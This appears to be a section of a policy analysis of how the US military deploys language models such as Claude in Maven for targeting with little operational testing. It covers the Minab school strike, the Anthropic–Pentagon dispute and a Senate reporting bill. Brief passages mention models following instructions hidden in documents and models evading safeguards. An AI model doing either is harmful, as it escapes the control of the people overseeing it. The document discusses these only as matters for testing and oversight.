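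Comparable figures for the language models that Maven now uses do not appear to be public. When the Department of Defense announces a new commercial model, it tends to cite data security. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that, according to the press releases, both had cleared Impact Level 5, an authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. This authorisation indicates that the portal should keep a document safe, but it does not measure whether the model will summarise the document correctly.

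The department has published some findings on model performance, such as those from its medical red-teaming pilot. But outsiders assessing models used for targeting have to rely on orders, deadlines, staff numbers and accounts of what went wrong.

### From an evaluation task force to a 30-day target

Before the current administration set its deadlines, the department was already interested in the kind of test developers use. Task Force Lima, which ran from August 2023 until December 2024, chose capability evaluations for testing generative AI. The department then replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was meant to get the technology to users quickly.

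Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set those deadlines on 9 January 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The strategy makes deployment within 30 days of a model's public release "a primary procurement criterion" and lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that can block rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

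The board can't waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes, but it could presumably waive the requirements in the department's test manuals, which are not statutes. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how fast the priority projects deploy AI, and metrics for how much people use it and how it affects missions. It doesn't require a benchmark for mistaken targets. The only benchmark it requires for the models themselves is for "objectivity", to keep out ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. This might measure factual accuracy to some extent.

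Thirty days is very little time to test a targeting system. If the headquarters ran the new model in its target-proposal assistant for the whole month, at the normal 180 entries a day, and no officer approved a wrong target, it would have 5,400 entries without a mistaken approval. By the rule of three, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be as high as 1 in 1,800, or about 36 mistaken strikes a year. However, the strategy doesn't require every new model to be used for targeting within a month. A unit could meet the 30-day goal by using the model to draft travel forms while testers examined it for more dangerous work.

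President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives testing more weight. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but also requires them to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It plans an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, have 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

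The memorandum assigns the test methods to named officials, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it doesn't identify an office responsible for assurance. They also write that it mandates the deployment of new models within a month, but that deadline is in the January strategy, not the memorandum. They are right that the memorandum directs no funding to the work.

Hegseth gave units the 30-day target for adopting models long before anyone had a deadline for explaining how to test them. The testing methods were due on 3 October, almost nine months after he set the target. The memorandum calls for the methods to be published only "where appropriate", so officials could have met the deadline without outsiders knowing.

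Critics dispute the memorandum's claim to combine speed and care. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties and constitutional rights.

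### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Claude through Palantir's Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign had struck 13,000 targets within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In March, the department made Maven a formal programme of record, which gave it long-term status.

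Besides proposing targets, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack it and with what munitions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described these functions at a Palantir conference in March. Public accounts mostly describe the platform as a whole, so it is hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the older software around it.

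The military mainly answers questions about safety by saying that people make the decisions. The Decoder explains that under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans gave the approval, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement that AI can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds".

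Both statements can be true, but the speed affects how meaningful the approval is. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets, they would need 500 hours of work in one day, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. Central Command could probably find that many people, but if it had only ten, each target would get about seven minutes. The number of reviewers and the time they spent would therefore be better evidence of the quality of the human check than the fact that a person approved each strike.

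Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that their users might be unable to keep up. Operational testing is meant to find such problems before a war by measuring how many errors officers catch as the number of proposals rises.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the airstrike was American. It counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more.

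The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October. Public information about AI's part in the strike comes mainly from journalists citing anonymous sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven then recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

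The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the site's label. The Decoder reports that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases and a delay in replacing the older one. The agency did not respond directly to those points.

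These accounts are compatible. The data were wrong, the software passed the error on, and the people who could have caught it did not. An analyst with the same records might have proposed the same building without AI. But Maven had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which may have left analysts less time to doubt them.

The failure closely resembles the farmhouse example, in which the model accurately summarises an old report. An out-of-date site list is also the first hazard in the analysis of the target-proposal assistant. A reading test would not have revealed the problem, because a model could read the Minab record perfectly and still recommend the school. Red-teamers who attacked only the model would probably have missed it too. Hazard analysts could have asked what happens when a building changes use, and required a recent image. Testers could have planted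 outdated records in an exercise and counted how many the staff approved. It is not publicly known whether anyone did either for Maven.

A human safeguard was also missing, because civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Starting in 2022, the department hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, Lawfare reports. Hegseth later drastically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress had created for this work, according to Michigan Public (2026). Tests of Maven that assumed a specialist would review such sites would no longer have applied without those specialists.

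Congress has had difficulty getting the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were calling for their release. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to publish the main investigation. Until they publish it, engineers outside the department can't tell whether the database, the software, the staffing or all three need fixing.

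The case of one school can't show whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. (The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.) The finding doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. But supporters who say that AI targeting protects civilians need a comparison showing that it does.

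### Israeli target-recommendation systems

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, much of which the Israeli military disputes, the army approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike.

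The Israel Defense Forces replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. Lavender is not a general-purpose model, so the case doesn't show how a language model would perform. If the officers were right, though, it shows that a force can run a reasonable statistical test and still have no threshold that a safety engineer would recognise. The test also covered only the list, not the decisions of the officer who had 20 seconds to review each target.

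### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The January strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

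Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, according to Particle News. The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that restricts lawful uses. NSPM-11 later turned a similar concern into policy. It requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

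Anthropic was therefore worried that the model would choose wrongly, while the department was worried that it would be unavailable. NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". By that definition, establishing that a model is reliable for targeting would require testing it in the conditions of that use. A contract or a general benchmark score cannot establish this.

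Anthropic objected to only some of the military's uses of Claude. The company's two prohibitions might not have covered an assistant that proposes targets for an officer to approve, because such an assistant is not an autonomous weapon. A supplier's restrictions can keep a model out of some dangerous uses, but the model still needs testing in the uses they allow.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a parallel case (see Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk. The court ruled on the department's power to exclude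 a supplier, and its decision did not depend on how well Claude chooses targets.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request in a brief that called the risk label a pretext (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 21 October). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

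The dispute created more work for testers. In May the department cleared eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their models on its classified networks. Any model that replaces Claude in Maven needs its own tests, because evidence about how Claude handled planted messages or local slang would not apply to its replacement. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to handle the added work.

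### Fewer testers and no public reports

The operational test office might have checked some of this work, but it has lost most of its staff. Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, saying they would remove redundant functions that the law didn't require and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

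GAO reported in June 2026 that the remaining staff had more programmes to follow, some in fields they didn't know well. For about two months they also lost access to test data that a contractor had managed. Staff told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The findings rest partly on the opinions of people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, but GAO also checked staffing data and documents, and itself concluded that the office could oversee less.

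The office's list of programmes also shrank, from 265 to 173, according to an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Some programmes left the list because the department had cancelled or merged them. Even so, there are now almost six programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee programmes on faster routes, which the law doesn't explicitly cover. An AI platform bought on such a route could otherwise enter service without the office examining it.

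By 31 July the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. In Congress, Warren and her colleagues point out that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever the main report is restricted, and they believe Congress always meant the public to see that version (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The removal makes it harder to tell whether a test was never done or just not published. If the office did examine a language model in 2026, its annual report would have been an obvious place for outsiders to learn about it.

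### A Senate bill on reporting

A bill from October 2026 would give the department more information about the models it buys. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes. It would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report:

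- who has access to a model's weights and training
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted
- security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour, within seven days of finding that the problem is material

Companies would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would help a hazard analyst at the headquarters, who currently depends on what the developer chooses to publish. For example, a report that a model had followed instructions hidden in a document would give the analyst good reason to test the assistant with planted messages.

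But the bill is mainly about security at the supplier. It would not require anyone to test a model for military use. A company also cannot know when an officer has approved the wrong house as a target. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The argument from urgency

The Pentagon argues for speed because it sees military AI as a race that a force with old models will lose. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, under secretary Emil Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The January strategy describes new models as "smarter and more robust every day", so a soldier who waits for testers has to keep using a worse tool. It also favours learning in the field, with feedback from users within days and updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

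Delaying a new model's deployment to test it carries a risk that critics sometimes overlook. If the new model would identify a school that the old model might miss, each week of testing prolongs that risk. The size of the risk depends on how the model is used, and a headquarters can estimate it.

Suppose the assistant's current model leads to five mistaken strikes a year. A new model would halve that if it works well, but it might have a hidden fault that raises the number to 25. Three months of testing would find the fault. If the new model is good, waiting those three months would result in about 0.6 more mistaken strikes than deploying it immediately. If it is faulty, immediate deployment would result in five extra mistaken strikes over the same period, even if the headquarters notices the fault after three months. Immediate deployment therefore leads to fewer expected mistaken strikes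 only if the chance of a fault is below one in nine, or below about one in 33 if the fault would go unnoticed for a year.

The figures are invented, but they show that the argument for speed depends on faults being rare or users noticing them quickly. Quick detection is doubtful in targeting, because perhaps nobody will go back to check who was in the house. It is more plausible for a model that drafts supply orders, since someone will complain when the wrong parts arrive. Learning from mistakes in the field also does much more harm when each mistake is a strike.

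Kane and Chaudhry object that current models are too unreliable for hasty evaluation. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. (A system that retrieves facts from military databases might do better, or it might repeat their errors.) They add that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that the barriers it had removed were not the only causes of delay.

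Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". After 13,000 strikes in a month, the war with Iran was still going on in late November. This casts doubt on the claim that speed defines victory, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

### Did anyone decide to substitute?

Official policy does not appear to let a developer's capability evaluations and red-teaming substitute for military testing. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 states that they are enough for military use, and NSPM-11 explicitly requires testing. The department's manual leaves out generative AI because test procedures are immature, so the omission does not endorse developers' results. Congress has also directed the department to develop ways of assessing models, and the Institute for National Strategic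 Studies notes that both chambers' drafts of the 2026 defence bill contained such provisions.

Developers' evaluations are more likely to replace military safety testing by default than by deliberate decision. A new model arrives within 30 days, with the developer's evaluations attached. The unit has no official procedure for testing it, the operational test office has few people to send, and a board can waive the department's requirements. Unless the commander delays using the model or pays for new tests, the unit has only the developer's evidence.

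Senior officials are still responsible for this. They chose the 30-day target, the waivers and the staff cuts, and could have delayed high-risk uses until test methods were ready. In her letter, Warren asked what analysis supported the cuts and noted that, as of May 2026, the department had given no justification for them.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a named official has to accept the risk when a programme skips required software analysis. A signed acceptance for the use of Claude in Maven would show that the department knew evidence was missing and went ahead anyway. If nobody signed one, the developer's tests may have replaced military ones without anyone having to defend the decision. No such acceptance appears to be public, and an investigator trying to establish which happened could start by requesting it.
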